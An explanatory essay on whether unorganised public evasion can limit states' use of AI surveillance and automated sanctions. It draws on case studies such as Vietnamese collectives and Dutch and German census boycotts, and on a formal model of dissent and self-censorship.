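# Whether quiet public noncompliance can limit AI-enabled control of populations

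## AI-enabled control and quiet noncompliance defined

AI-enabled control is a state's use of automated sensing, identification and scoring to detect and correct the behaviour of a whole population. It usually relies on cameras that recognise faces, databases that join up tax, travel and medical records, and software that flags people as suspicious. Quiet noncompliance is rule-breaking or evasion by many people without leaders, organisation or public demands. Examples include covering one's face, giving an old address and leaving a fine unpaid. Rulers faced such behaviour for centuries before computers existed, and scholars still disagree about how much it achieved. Whether it can limit a state that automates surveillance and punishment is a newer question.

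Such systems exist under both elected governments and dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of them: the number-plate cameras of the company Flock Safety in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, a system that recommends targets to the Israeli military in Gaza, a policing platform in Xinjiang in western China, and face-recognition payment in the Moscow metro. Pooled databases, weak oversight and safeguards that users could skip appeared in both democracies and autocracies. The comparison relies on public documents about systems that their owners often prefer to keep obscure. It is a good guide to how the systems work, but it examines what makes control easier and does not assess how well people can limit it.

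### The control loop

In outline, an AI-enabled control system collects data, identifies people, judges their behaviour, imposes a sanction, adjusts the rules, and then repeats these steps. For example, a town might charge drivers for entering its centre and enforce the charge with cameras that read number plates.

In the collection step, a camera at the edge of the town centre photographs every passing car and records the time. Even at this step, the town depends on drivers to display readable number plates and on a technician to keep the lens clean and the power on.

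Next, to identify the car, software turns the picture into a string of characters and looks it up in the vehicle register, which returns an owner and an address. The register holds only what owners declared and clerks typed, so if a car changed hands last month and nobody filed the form, the letter goes to the wrong house. Real systems have the same problem. Sania and colleagues cite reports that many national police databases in the United States, the kind that Flock's cameras connect to, are routinely out of date or wrong. Such errors do not always help the evader, since a false match can bring the police to someone who did nothing.

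A program then judges, for example, whether a car has paid that day. The rule can be crude even when the sensors are sophisticated. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, but simple rules rather than machine learning pick out the people whom police detain. Judging requires almost nothing from the public, but it does require officials to write the rule and sometimes an official to review the result. That review can be meaningless. Police who search Flock's records must log a reason, but investigators found the entries often so vague that audits were worthless.

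The town then posts a fine, and again it depends on the driver, who has to open the envelope and pay. If she does not, the town needs a court, a bailiff or a clamping crew. Their hours limit its enforcement capacity, the number of sanctions it can impose in a given period. An automated sanction, which a system imposes without a person deciding the case, increases that capacity. The town might take the money straight from the driver's bank account, or block the renewal of her licence. It would no longer need her cooperation, but it would need the bank's or the licensing office's.

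Finally, officials read the month's figures and respond by moving a camera, doubling the fine, or putting the records to a use that nobody mentioned at the start. Moscow introduced its metro system, called Sfera, as a modern way to pay. By 2022 police had detained 141 residents over protests after the system identified them, and people with a history of protesting reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Officials had changed what they were looking for in the faces the cameras collected. At this step a ruler depends on accurate figures and on subordinates who will report that a scheme is going badly. A state that meets widespread evasion can also escalate here, by broadening surveillance, raising penalties or using force.

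### Quiet noncompliance and its neighbours

Quiet noncompliance occurs when a few thousand of the town's drivers, none of whom has asked the others to, let mud build up on their plates, keep their cars registered at a cousin's address, or ignore the letters. Drivers can also fight the charge in other ways. If they march on the town hall, that is protest. If a driver tells the newspapers that she will drive in without paying and accept the penalty, in order to shame the council into changing the law, that is civil disobedience. A motorists' association that instructs its members to withhold payment until the council gives way is organising a boycott. Painting over a camera lens is sabotage, which one person may be able to do alone. A family can also emigrate, which takes them out of the cameras' reach but leaves the charge unchanged for everyone else.

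The line between quiet noncompliance and other resistance blurs in practice, and writers draw it in different places. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), the political scientist James C. Scott used the term everyday resistance for small, undeclared acts by which subordinate people blunt the demands of the powerful. His list is broader than quiet noncompliance, running from foot-dragging and feigned ignorance to arson and anonymous threats. Milan's *Resistance in the data-driven society* (2024) groups resistance by tactic, putting sabotage with polluting the data that companies collect, and boycotts with hiding one's face from a camera. Whether resistance is organised is a more useful distinction when the question is what limits a ruler. Scott points out that when thousands of peasants fail to comply, the state finds no organisation to ban and no leaders to round up or buy off. But a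 government that wanted to bargain would also find nobody to bargain with, and nobody who could call off the evasion in return for a concession.

Milan also separates uncoordinated acts, which she describes as seemingly invisible, from coordinated ones that people design to be noticed. This leaves out acts in plain sight that nobody coordinates. Hidden noncompliance consists of acts that the state cannot easily see, like the muddy plate and the cousin's address. Open noncompliance happens in full view but without organisation. For example, drivers with clean plates each enter the centre, pay nothing and ignore the fine.

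Hidden evaders are safe as long as nobody can tie the act to them, and if somebody does, they can often explain it away or retreat. Scott notes that squatters who have never claimed a right to the land can leave when they face force and drift back later. Open evaders have no such cover, because the town has a perfect record of them. They are protected by the number of other people it would also have to punish. Hidden evasion therefore disrupts the loop at collection and identification, while open evasion leaves the data intact and makes the sanction harder to apply. Sharper cameras threaten hidden evaders, and automated fines are a greater threat to open ones. Hidden evasion also makes it hard for neighbours and the government to learn how many people reject the rule. Open evasion lets both count them, which helps it spread but may also provoke a response, as it has against Iranian women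 who go out without the compulsory headscarf.

### Infrapolitics and social nonmovements

Scott, who had done fieldwork among Malaysian rice farmers, later named the hidden side of politics "infrapolitics" in *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*. Like infrared light, this struggle is invisible, largely by design, because people who would lose an open confrontation have good reason to avoid one. It also resembles infrastructure, because the talk, habits and petty violations of quiet years supply much of the footing for later open politics. Scott pairs quiet acts with open ones that have the same aim. Squatters settle on an estate a few at a time instead of seizing it in a public land invasion, and soldiers desert instead of mutinying. People who act quietly seek the land or the way home, and forgo any recognition of a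 right to it. *The Infrapolitics of Algorithmic Resistance* (Fabrino Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida, 2023) applies the term to people who misspell words to get past automated moderation, or wear masks and make-up that confuse facial recognition. Scott thought that quiet methods work best where supervision is hardest, and compared the ease of taking firewood from a vast forest with the trouble of stealing grain from a guarded granary. Automated sensing makes places like the forest easier to supervise, so his account does not automatically apply to AI-enabled control.

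The sociologist Asef Bayat's *Life as Politics* (2010) offers a concept that fits the open form better. A social nonmovement is, in his phrase, the collective action of noncollective actors, meaning that millions of people separately do similar, contentious things in ordinary life. His cases include the urban poor who build without permission and trade on the pavement, women who let some hair show under the headscarf, and young people who dress and amuse themselves as they please. They quietly do what they want instead of petitioning for it, and with little ideology. Numbers matter because a forbidden act that enough people perform begins to look normal and then legitimate. The participants find one another through what Bayat calls passive networks, by noticing that a stranger dresses the same way or sells from the same sort of stall. Each gains alone, but they often defend their gains together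 when the demolition crew or the morality police arrive.

Bayat argued in 2010 that authoritarian regimes look omnipotent but are "soft states" that lack the capacity, consistency and machinery to impose full control, and that nonmovements grow in the resulting gaps. If a state can fill those gaps with cameras, his premise weakens, though recording an offence does not by itself punish it.

### Whether private evasion counts

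Not everyone would call quiet noncompliance resistance. Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance in Canada, uses the term "counter-governance" for citizens' interventions that contest the power of the states and companies behind AI. Under Attard-Frost's test, which Computer Weekly described in early 2026, an action must be an overtly political, deliberate attempt to challenge or disrupt state or industry control. Opting out of AI for privacy or personal ethics does not pass unless it is part of a broader effort to reshape governance. The article's example of success is Sidewalk Labs, a data-driven district that Google's parent company proposed for Toronto's waterfront and abandoned after extensive public opposition. Scattered private refusals would have struggled to stop the project, because someone who declines to be scanned changes her own exposure but not who decides on the scanners.

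Organising openly is easier in Toronto than in Xinjiang, but it may achieve little even in democracies. *AI Countergovernance* (Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the communities and workers affected by AI have little funding and no decision-making power.

Scott had met an older form of the objection, which he associates with the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese. On this view, petty evasions are unorganised and self-serving, have no revolutionary consequences, and accommodate the order they cheat. Scott partly accepts the last point, since a poacher who hides does in a way acknowledge the law. But he replies that where open defiance can be fatal, a scholar who counts only open defiance may be measuring how repressive the regime is.

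Bayat, who is more sympathetic, worries instead that if any act against the powerful counts as resistance, then reciting a subversive poem in private falls into the same category as taking up arms. Poor families in Cairo or Tehran who tap the electricity supply illegally do so to get electricity, not to defy anybody. Coping can even help sustain a government, because people who look after themselves save it money, and governments often encourage self-help as long as it does not turn into opposition.

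Motive matters little to the narrower question of whether evasion limits a ruler. Mud on a license plate defeats the camera whether the driver is a dissident or just wants to save money. Attard-Frost's objection applies at a later stage, because evasion that leaves the same people in charge may also leave them free to try again.

### Four strengths of a check

Much of the disagreement about quiet noncompliance arises because people mean different outcomes by "a check on power". The smallest of these outcomes is relief for individuals. A driver with an unreadable plate saves money, but the charge, the cameras and everyone else's fines stay the same.

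Weaker enforcement affects the population at large. The rule remains on paper, but the authority applies it less often or less fully. The Malaysian farmers Scott studied weakened the official Islamic tithe in this way. It remained in force in name, but they mostly did not deliver it.

Withdrawal of a programme means that the state gives up a system or repeals the rule behind it. Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck, its welfare-fraud detector, because of a series of bias audits, and mass evasion played no part. Tests had shown that the system was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly. It is the only one of the six systems compared by Sania and colleagues that officials have formally dismantled. A later council can reverse such a withdrawal.

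A limit on a ruler is lasting if it holds even when the ruler wants the power back. The clearest case is a constitutional ban that courts enforce. Scott suggests that custom can do something similar. Once evasion has become normal, people expect to get away with it, and a government that later tries to enforce the rule seriously faces more political and administrative difficulty. But he also gives a reason for doubt, which is that people who evade a rule without contesting it leave their rulers in control of what is said and done in public.

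Noncompliance can succeed in one way and fail in another. The town might scrap its plate cameras because too many plates were unreadable, and then require a tracking device in every car. The drivers would have got the camera programme withdrawn but lost the relief that muddy plates gave them.

The question has two parts. When a state runs its control loop with AI, which of these strengths can hidden or open noncompliance reach through changes in what individuals dare to do, corrupted data, overloaded enforcement, uncooperative officials, or growth into open protest? And when does the state find it worthwhile to escalate, leaving people under tighter control than they were trying to avoid?

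## What quiet noncompliance achieved before AI

The best-documented case of quiet noncompliance overturning a national policy comes from the rice villages of northern Vietnam. The Communist government began merging family farms into collectives there in the late 1950s, then handed farming back to families during the 1980s. The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet spent more than a decade researching why, in Vietnam's National Archives and in the countryside of the Red River Delta. In *The power of everyday politics* (2005), he concluded that the government gave up collective farming because villagers had made it unworkable, not for ideological reasons. The villagers had acted individually or in small groups, without open opposition.

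### How small acts ended collective farming

Members of a collective worked the pooled fields in teams and earned points for each task. After the harvest, the collective paid its taxes, sold a quota of rice to the state at a low price, and divided the rest according to points. Careless work usually earned as many points as careful work, and the whole collective shared the loss. Suppose an hour of proper weeding adds a kilogram of rice to the harvest of a collective of 200 families. A family that skimps on that hour loses five grams. It can spend the time on the small private plot the rules left each household, and keep everything that grows there.

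If all 200 families do this, each of them loses a full kilogram for every hour of weeding it skips. The harvest falls, the collective struggles to meet its quota, and the state has less rice for its cities and its army. An inspector who visits any one field finds only weeds and tired people. The government has no strike to break, and it cannot lock up all the families, because it needs them in the fields.

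Vietnamese officials tried to repair the collectives, and enlarged them during the wars of the 1960s and 1970s. But every remedy depended on the families who were skimping, and Kerkvliet finds that villagers frustrated these attempts. Some villages then secretly divided collective fields among households, often with the connivance of their own leaders. In 1981 the party allowed collectives to contract fields out to households, presenting the change as an improvement to the collectives. In 1988 it recognised the family as the basic unit of farming. Calling these changes reform let the government legalise what people were already doing without admitting defeat.

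The order of events supports this account. Kerkvliet dates the collectives' collapse from within to 1974–1981, before national policy changed, and he draws on both archives and village research to compare what farmers did with what officials knew. But the late 1970s also brought war with Cambodia and China, shrinking foreign aid and food shortages, and a richer government might have put up with bad harvests for much longer. The most plausible reading is that villagers made the collectives unproductive and the crisis left the government unable to tolerate low production. Villagers needed more than twenty years to succeed, and they ate less while the harvests were poor.

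### The village that gave everyday resistance its name

Scott's *Weapons of the weak*, a 1985 study of class relations in a Malaysian village, did the most to establish the case for treating quiet noncompliance as politics. Between 1978 and 1980 he did fieldwork in a rice-growing community of 70 households in the state of Kedah, and he called the village Sedaka to protect the people who lived there. Irrigation and new seeds, part of the Green Revolution, had made two crops a year possible. Larger farmers profited and then hired combine harvesters, which took away much of the paid work that poorer families relied on.

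Scott wanted to settle an argument with Marxist theorists, who held that poor people put up with their position because they have absorbed the outlook of the rich. So he compared what poor villagers said in front of their better-off neighbours with what they said and did out of earshot. They were mostly deferential in public, but in private they mocked the rich, pilfered grain and worked slowly. As Lahusen puts it in an essay on Scott's book, subordinate classes can resist while appearing to resign themselves to their lot.

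This is good evidence of what the poor thought, but weaker evidence that they could change much, because their record was mixed. The farmers wore down the official Islamic tithe, but the poor failed to keep out combine harvesters. Gangs of women who transplanted the rice seedlings tried, without declaring a strike, to withhold their labour from farmers who had hired the machines. They went back to planting after the farmers let it be known that they could bring in workers from outside. The tithe collectors could get grain only from the farmers who were withholding it, whereas the larger farmers had replaced the harvesters with machines and could threaten to replace the planters with outside workers. The tithe was also a minor matter for the government, which had little reason to prosecute the farmers because its ruling party was competing with an Islamic opposition for their votes.

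### Refusing to be counted

Refusing a census is more relevant to AI-enabled control because the state is collecting data rather than rice. Census offices also count the people who refuse, so the results are easier to measure. Quiet refusal was sometimes more important than the protests that most accounts focus on.

The Dutch census of 1971 was the first that the national statistics office, CBS, processed by computer. CBS collected names so that officials could check answers against the population register, and many people remembered that the register had helped the German occupiers deport Jews. The opposition was well organised. CBS's *Census forms burned in the street* describes a national committee that held meetings around the country, 25 organisations that called for a boycott, and a youth centre that sold yellow stars bearing the national emergency number. Before the count, ministers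 promised to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months and not to prosecute children of Jews or Resistance fighters for refusing to take part.

Just over 23,000 people refused, or 0.2% of the population. CBS had no answers from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3%, most of whom had not been at home. Some of them may have gone out on purpose to avoid refusing openly. In *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (2012), the historian Larry Frohman writes that 30% of the Dutch population did not return their forms. The CBS figure is more believable because it comes from the count itself, and the census produced sufficient information on nearly every subject. Officials filled the gaps from municipal records, which proved unreliable only for religion and occupation.

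The refusal figures leave out an unknown number of people who lied. *The history of the GDPR*, a course by the Dutch research data archive DANS, notes that a growing number of people gave false answers because refusing could bring a fine of 500 guilders or a prison sentence.

The larger effect came ten years later and needed no campaign on the scale of 1971. Trial counts for the 1981 census suggested that at least a quarter of the population would not respond, and the government cancelled it. Linder (2004) recounts in *The Dutch Virtual Census 2001* that parliament withdrew the Census Act in 1991 and the statisticians turned to administrative registers and sample surveys. Schulte Nordholt, in *The Dutch Census 2011*, calls the new method cheaper and more socially acceptable. Dutch people got rid of the census form mainly by making it clear that too few of them would fill it in, but the state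 still compiles statistics about them, now using records that individual households cannot withhold.

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. A boycott movement appeared suddenly in January, and by early March its coordinating office in Hamburg counted 400 groups. A survey for the interior ministry later that year found that 45% of the population disagreed that everyone should complete the form. But the boycott never took place, because the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start. Opponents from the established parties had challenged the census law in court instead of protesting in the streets.

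The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) established a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets individuals decide whether to disclose their personal data and how it is used. The state can restrict that right only by a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. The court upheld the census questions but struck down the clauses that let officials pass individual records to other authorities and use census answers to correct local population registers.

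This second prohibition protected a good deal of quiet noncompliance. According to Frohman, some men had registered in West Berlin to escape the draft while living elsewhere, and others kept registrations in several towns to benefit from looser rules on unemployment assistance or on vetting for public jobs. He mentions a professor registered in five cities at once. These people could not have defended their false addresses in public, but lawyers arguing about privacy defended them without having to mention the addresses. The result was the most lasting of the four kinds of limit defined earlier, since later governments had to rewrite their laws on policing, identity cards and registration to fit it. A named group of complainants won this limit, with an independent court and a large open movement behind them, rather than people who quietly did not comply.

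The West German government rewrote the census law and tried again in May 1987. In trial counts the year before, about 40% of people in Stuttgart had refused to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can't Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. In Dortmund, 40% had not taken part, according to *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit*, an article published by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union. By the end of April there were about 1,000 boycott groups, and only the Green Party organised the boycott nationally. Police raided at least 150 homes, offices and print shops in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate alone.

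The movement split over whether to be quiet. Supporters of the hard line wanted people to hand their blank forms to the boycott groups, which would publish the total to encourage others. Many Greens preferred a soft boycott of delay, evasion and false answers plausible enough to pass the census offices' checks. Petra Kelly, one of their leaders, sent the Bonn census office 125 questions that she wanted answered before deciding whether to complete her form. Critics argued that the soft boycott broke up the movement's solidarity and anonymity, so officials could deal with evaders one at a time.

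During the boycott of West Germany's 1987 census, officials pressed even hard-line refusers to comply. In Freiburg, the Humanistische Union article reports, missing returns fell from about 18% in August to under 3% in November, after the city sent out notices threatening penalties. The federal government told parliament the following February that over 98% of the population had taken part (Bundesregierung, 1988). Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), written from the boycott's side, put the number still holding out at over a million. The two claims are consistent, because 2% of West Germany's roughly 61 million inhabitants is about 1.2 million. By the spring, most cities reported that fewer than 1% were still refusing, and as a last resort the law let officials complete the missing forms from the population registers.

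It is harder to judge how much damage the false answers did. The government found no sign of deliberate falsification on any notable scale and rated the data about as good as those of 1970. But a well-made false answer leaves no sign, and data protection rules prevented the statisticians from rechecking individual returns. Evasion certainly cost money, and the government complained that mass-produced enquiries like Kelly's had caused considerable extra work. But Statistisches Bundesamt's *Volkszählung 1987* (1992), the federal statistical office's own review, attributes the high cost of the census mainly to the new privacy safeguards and the unexpectedly large number of people who returned their forms by post. Those postal returns were legal, and they may have cost the authorities more than the boycott did.

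The Dutch government cancelled a census because trials pointed to 25% non-response, while the German government went ahead in 1987 after trials showed 40% and got answers from nearly everyone. Trials evidently predict poorly what people do once fines begin to arrive. The outcomes also differed because of how much each government would spend to get answers. Germany still gave up the method after 1987. It held no census around 2000, and Zensus 2022, the current German census office, describes the 2011 and 2022 counts as register-based, with most of the data coming from existing administrative records.

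### China's birth limits

In the late 1970s some poor Chinese villages began secretly dividing collective fields among households, much as Vietnamese villages did. By 1983 nearly all of rural China farmed that way, with the leadership's approval. During those same years the government set out to restrict most couples to one child. Villagers used the same methods against that policy but did not defeat it.

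Rural families evaded China's one-child policy on a large scale. Pregnant women stayed with relatives in another district until they had given birth. Parents left a daughter unregistered so that they could try again for a son, and village officials, who had to live among these families, often left births out of their reports. Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy found that the 2010 census counted about four million more 20-year-olds than the number of births recorded in 1990. The census also found about 13 million people without the household registration that gives access to schools and other services.

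Evasion did not end China's birth limits. In 1983 doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in a campaign that local officials often enforced by coercion. The party then softened the rule, and by the end of the decade most provinces allowed rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second. Evasion probably helped bring about that concession, although its effect is hard to separate from that of villagers' anger at the campaign. Around 1991 the party tightened enforcement again by making local leaders' careers depend on meeting birth targets. Families who broke the rules paid heavy fines, and many of their unregistered children could not easily go to school or see a doctor. The one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015, when the government dropped it because it had come to fear an ageing population and too few births.

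The same state faced the same villagers in both struggles, so its determination or repressiveness cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Families who secretly farmed their own fields grew more grain, which the state needed, while families who secretly had another child added to the births it was trying to reduce. Village officials also concealed births, so the figures that reached Beijing made the limits look more successful than they were, which may have helped protect the policy.

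### Do small acts matter?

Scholars have always argued about this literature, and the most familiar complaint is that it romanticizes resistance. In "The Romance of Resistance" (1990), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod warned that scholars too readily read every small defiance as a sign that power was failing. The German census boycott is an example. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an alle diejenigen, die sich nicht ohne weiteres volkszählen ließen*, an open letter to people who had resisted the census, called the opposition extremely successful and put it well above 10% of the population. Only a small fraction of that number held out. The letter treated resistance "in all its different variations" as successful, so even someone who complained and then filled in the form could count as evidence of success.

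Scott replied to his critics that open defiance can be fatal. *Everyday Forms of Peasant Resistance*, which applies his ideas to seven countries from Poland to Zimbabwe, relies on the same argument. This argument explains why people choose foot-dragging, but it does not show that foot-dragging works. Kerkvliet answers the critics better because he looked for the effects of villagers' behaviour in the government's own records, though a sceptic can dispute how much of the collapse to credit to them.

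A second objection is that evasion relieves pressure on a system and so helps it survive. This has some merit, since private plots helped to feed Vietnamese villagers during the long years when the collectives did not feed them properly. Without the plots, villagers might have rebelled or the government might have changed course sooner. The Communist Party gave up the collectives but is still in power. The defence is that evasion can bring both relief and change. The collectives lost the effort that families put into their own plots, so the same behaviour made the system bearable for families and unproductive for the state. The objection depends on whether villagers would otherwise have rebelled, which nobody knows.

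The hardest objection to answer is that historians may credit foot-dragging with ending policies because they start from the policies that collapsed. People may have dragged their feet just as much under policies that survived. Soviet collective farmers did so for about sixty years, saving their best work for private plots that took up around 3% of the farmland and produced about a quarter of the country's farm output. The government tolerated this and, from the 1970s, bought huge amounts of grain abroad rather than break up the farms. Anyone who studied only Vietnam and China would badly overestimate what such behaviour can do. Hidden acts that authorities crushed early, or that never spread, probably left even less trace.

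Defenders can point out that the record is also biased the other way, since governments seldom cite evasion as the reason for a reform. Census refusals are useful evidence because officials counted them whether or not they succeeded, and the counts are discouraging for both hidden and open noncompliance. In both countries, the refusals officials counted were a tiny share of the population once the state enforced the law. The Dutch government cancelled its 1981 census over refusals that officials expected but had not counted.

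### What the successes share

The authorities could give way without losing much over Vietnam's collectives, the Malaysian tithe and the cancelled Dutch census. Contracts with households gave the Vietnamese government more rice than the collectives had, Dutch statisticians already had good registers, and the Malaysian ruling party needed votes more than it needed the tithe. The Soviet government could use oil revenue to make up for bad harvests, so it felt less need to give way. The German government could have given way in 1987, but it had staked its authority on the census and was prepared to enforce it with raids and fines.

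The successful evaders also withheld something the authorities could not easily obtain by force, such as careful weeding or honest answers. Chinese officials enforcing the birth limits relied less on willing effort, since a doctor could sterilise a woman against her will. In the villages that succeeded, local enforcers mostly ignored the evasion or joined in. That was not enough by itself, because Chinese village officials also ignored or helped with evasion of the birth limits until the party tied their careers to the results.

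The German ruling of 1983 does not fit this pattern. It resulted from organisation, lawyers and a court that the government obeyed, and unlike the quiet successes, it forbade the state from doing something it still wanted to do. Vietnamese farmers changed how their government got its rice, and Dutch households changed how theirs got its statistics. When people quietly opposed the goal itself, as Chinese parents did, some families won exemptions and others relied on concealment, but the policy continued for decades.

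## How surveillance and punishment shape a person's choice to comply

Most people in Freiburg who had held back their 1987 census forms sent them in after the city threatened penalties. Many Chinese parents who wanted another child had one anyway and paid the fine. The state could identify and penalize rule-breakers in both cases, but the two groups chose differently. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such choices. The model has one authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, and a population that wants to express some dissent but also to avoid punishment.

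### How the model works

Each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1. On an invented scale for online criticism, 0 might be silence, 0.2 a complaint about late buses, 0.4 a post that blames the mayor, and 1 a call for the government to resign. Each person also has a boldness, β, a positive number that measures how much she cares about acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment. She chooses an act, a, between 0 and δ. She self-censors if she chooses an act below δ to avoid punishment.

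The authority has three settings. Its tolerance, τ, is the level of dissent it lets pass. Its surveillance rate, ν, is the baseline probability that it observes an act, however mild. Its severity, ψ, determines how much a punishment hurts. More dissenting acts are easier to notice, so the probability that the authority observes an act is

$$\nu + (1-\nu)\,a$$

At a surveillance rate of 0.5, the authority notices half of the mildest acts, 70% of acts at level 0.4, and every act at level 1.

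The authority punishes only acts that it observes and that exceed its tolerance. Under uniform punishment, every such act carries the same penalty, ψ. The paper's example is a government that withdraws press access from any reporter it considers antagonistic. Under proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ(a − τ), where a is the level of the act and τ is the authority's tolerance. The penalty therefore grows with the size of the infraction, like a speeding fine that rises with every kilometre per hour over the limit.

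A person gains β from each extra unit of dissent she expresses. She weighs this gain against the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authority observes her, and picks the act with the highest net gain.

Under uniform punishment, the smallest step over the line already carries the full penalty. Someone who wants only slightly more than the authority allows would risk a great deal for very little, so she stays at τ. Once a person has decided to cross the line, she may as well do everything she wants. She does so only if

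$$\beta > (1-\nu)\,\psi \quad\text{and}\quad \delta > \frac{\beta\tau + \nu\psi}{\beta - (1-\nu)\,\psi}$$

Under uniform punishment, a person who wants to dissent beyond the tolerated limit τ but won't risk punishment acts exactly at τ. Suppose the surveillance rate is 0.5, the severity ψ is 1 and the tolerance τ is 0.2. A person with a boldness of 2 will defy the authority if her desired dissent is above 0.6, and will otherwise stay within the limit. Even people with the strongest possible wish to dissent comply unless their boldness exceeds ψ/(1 − τ), which is 1.25 here. The surveillance rate does not affect this threshold, because the authority notices the most extreme acts anyway. Defiance therefore requires both boldness and a strong wish to dissent.

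Under proportional punishment, the first small step over the line carries almost no penalty. As the act grows, so do both the penalty and the probability that the authority notices, so the expected cost climbs faster and faster while the satisfaction grows at a steady rate. At some point the next step is no longer worth taking:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\tau + \frac{\beta - \nu\psi}{(1-\nu)\,\psi}\right)$$

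A person who wants to dissent less than d does what she wants. A person who wants to dissent more cuts back to d, or to τ if d is no higher than τ. So moderates act exactly as they wish despite the rule, while the most discontented hold back part of what they would like to say. The formula does not apply when the authority sees everything (ν = 1). Then a person does everything she wants if her boldness is at least equal to the severity of punishment, and otherwise complies.

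### How much room surveillance leaves

Take a person with a boldness of 0.8, facing proportional punishment with a severity of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2. At a surveillance rate of 0.5,

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(0.2 + \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.5}\right) = 0.40$$

so she can afford to blame the mayor. Compared with grumbling about the buses at 0.2, she gains 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in satisfaction. The authority has a 70% chance of noticing, and the penalty is only 0.2, so she expects to lose 0.14. If she went further, to 0.5, the gain would be 0.24 and the expected loss 0.225, which is a worse bargain.

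At a surveillance rate of 0.7, the largest infraction worth committing falls to about 0.27. At 0.75 it falls to 0.2, which is the authority's tolerance. The authority then notices acts just above 0.2 four times out of five. With a punishment severity of 1, the expected punishment is 0.8, which equals the person's boldness, so she gains nothing from even the smallest infraction.

As surveillance increases, the room for noncompliance shrinks slowly and then quickly. With no baseline surveillance, a person's best act of noncompliance would be 0.5. Raising the surveillance rate to 0.5 lowers that to 0.4, and raising it to 0.75 lowers it to 0.2. If real people behave like this, a government that already watches a good deal gains more from better cameras than one that is just starting. With surveillance still at 0.5, a punishment severity of about 1.33 also leaves no room for noncompliance, so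 a state with poor sensors can make up for them with harsher threats.

Uniform punishment would have stopped the same person at 0.2 at any surveillance rate, because her boldness of 0.8 is below 1.25. An automated system that blocks a person's bank account for any violation, large or small, therefore suppresses minor rule-breaking more thoroughly than one that issues graduated fines. But it gives the few people bold enough to break the rule no reason to break it only a little.

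### An authority that learns by trial and error

In the model, an authority can end all dissent in any population by tolerating none, observing everything, and threatening a punishment worse than even the boldest person would accept. Everybody then complies, so the authority never has to carry out its threat. No individual can do better by changing her behaviour alone, so the arrangement is stable (a Nash equilibrium). It also places no burden on the authority, because the model counts only the dissent people express, weighted by how much the authority minds it, and the punishments the authority carries out. The model leaves out the expense of surveillance and of threats that nobody tests.

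Real rulers do not know how bold each citizen is, and few can introduce such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that adjusts its policy by trial and error. The simulated population had 100,000 people, whose desired dissent averaged 0.25 and whose boldness averaged 2. Most people had little of either, and a few had a lot. The authority started with random moderate settings. In each round, which stands for a few days or weeks, it changed one of its three settings slightly, everyone chose their best response, and the authority kept the change unless its total cost went up.

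In the run with uniform punishment that the paper describes in detail, the authority began with low tolerance for dissent but lacked the surveillance and severity to enforce it, so almost everyone expressed all the dissent they wanted. Harsher punishment would have meant punishing nearly the whole population, so the authority loosened its rules, and by about round 250 it tolerated everything. Between rounds 250 and 750, it lowered its tolerance again while raising surveillance and severity. The most outspoken people reduced their dissent slightly to stay within the limit, then reduced it further as the limit tightened. Punishment costs spiked around round 750, when the authority was punishing the people bold enough to hold out. It gradually wore them down as well, and by round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent.

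The authority in the simulation has no plan, so the reversal probably comes from its rule for deciding which changes to keep. While the authority tolerates everything, it punishes nobody, so raising surveillance or the severity of punishment adds nothing to its costs, and both can drift upwards unchecked. Once they are high, a small cut in tolerance makes people comply without much punishment. Something similar could happen in a real city that installs cameras during a lenient period, when few residents have reason to object.

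Daymude and colleagues compare the sequence to Mao Zedong's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57. Mao encouraged educated Chinese to criticise the government, and when they began to demand a share of power, he sent thousands of them to penal camps or labour exile. The order of events is similar, but Mao chose to reverse course abruptly, whereas the simulated authority could change only in small random steps.

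The outcome also depended on the population. Across thousands of combinations of average boldness and desired dissent, each with 50 runs of 10,000 rounds, the authority usually ended up either suppressing nearly all dissent or tolerating nearly all of it. Under proportional punishment, the dividing line between these outcomes was an average boldness of about 1.2, however much dissent people wanted. Uniform punishment led to suppression in a much larger range of populations, but each increase in average boldness delayed it by more than the last.

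A simplified case shows where the protection comes from. Suppose the authority sees everything, tolerates nothing and punishes proportionally, so that a person defies it only if her boldness is at least ψ. If boldness follows the same kind of distribution as in the simulation, with an average of b, the share of people who defy is $e^{-\psi/b}$. Every unit of dissent they express costs the authority 1 for the dissent itself and ψ for punishing it, so its total cost is proportional to

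$$(1+\psi)\,e^{-\psi/b}$$

If average boldness is 0.8, the authority's cost falls as soon as it starts to punish, so it keeps increasing the severity. If average boldness is 3, the cost rises from 1 to about 1.5 at a severity of 2, because mild punishment changes few people's behaviour and the authority has to punish almost everyone. An authority that raises severity in small steps therefore turns back. But at a severity of 6 the cost is below 1 again and continues to fall, so an authority willing to jump straight to very harsh punishment avoids being deterred by the initial rise.

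The obstacle also disappears if punishment costs the authority nothing. An automated fine costs the state almost nothing to impose and brings in money. Without the cost of punishment, the authority's total cost is $e^{-\psi/b}$, which falls as severity increases, however bold the population is. The protection that bold populations have in the simulation therefore depends on the assumption that punishment is costly, which automated sanctions are making less realistic. A limit on the number of punishments would restore an obstacle, but the model has no such limit.

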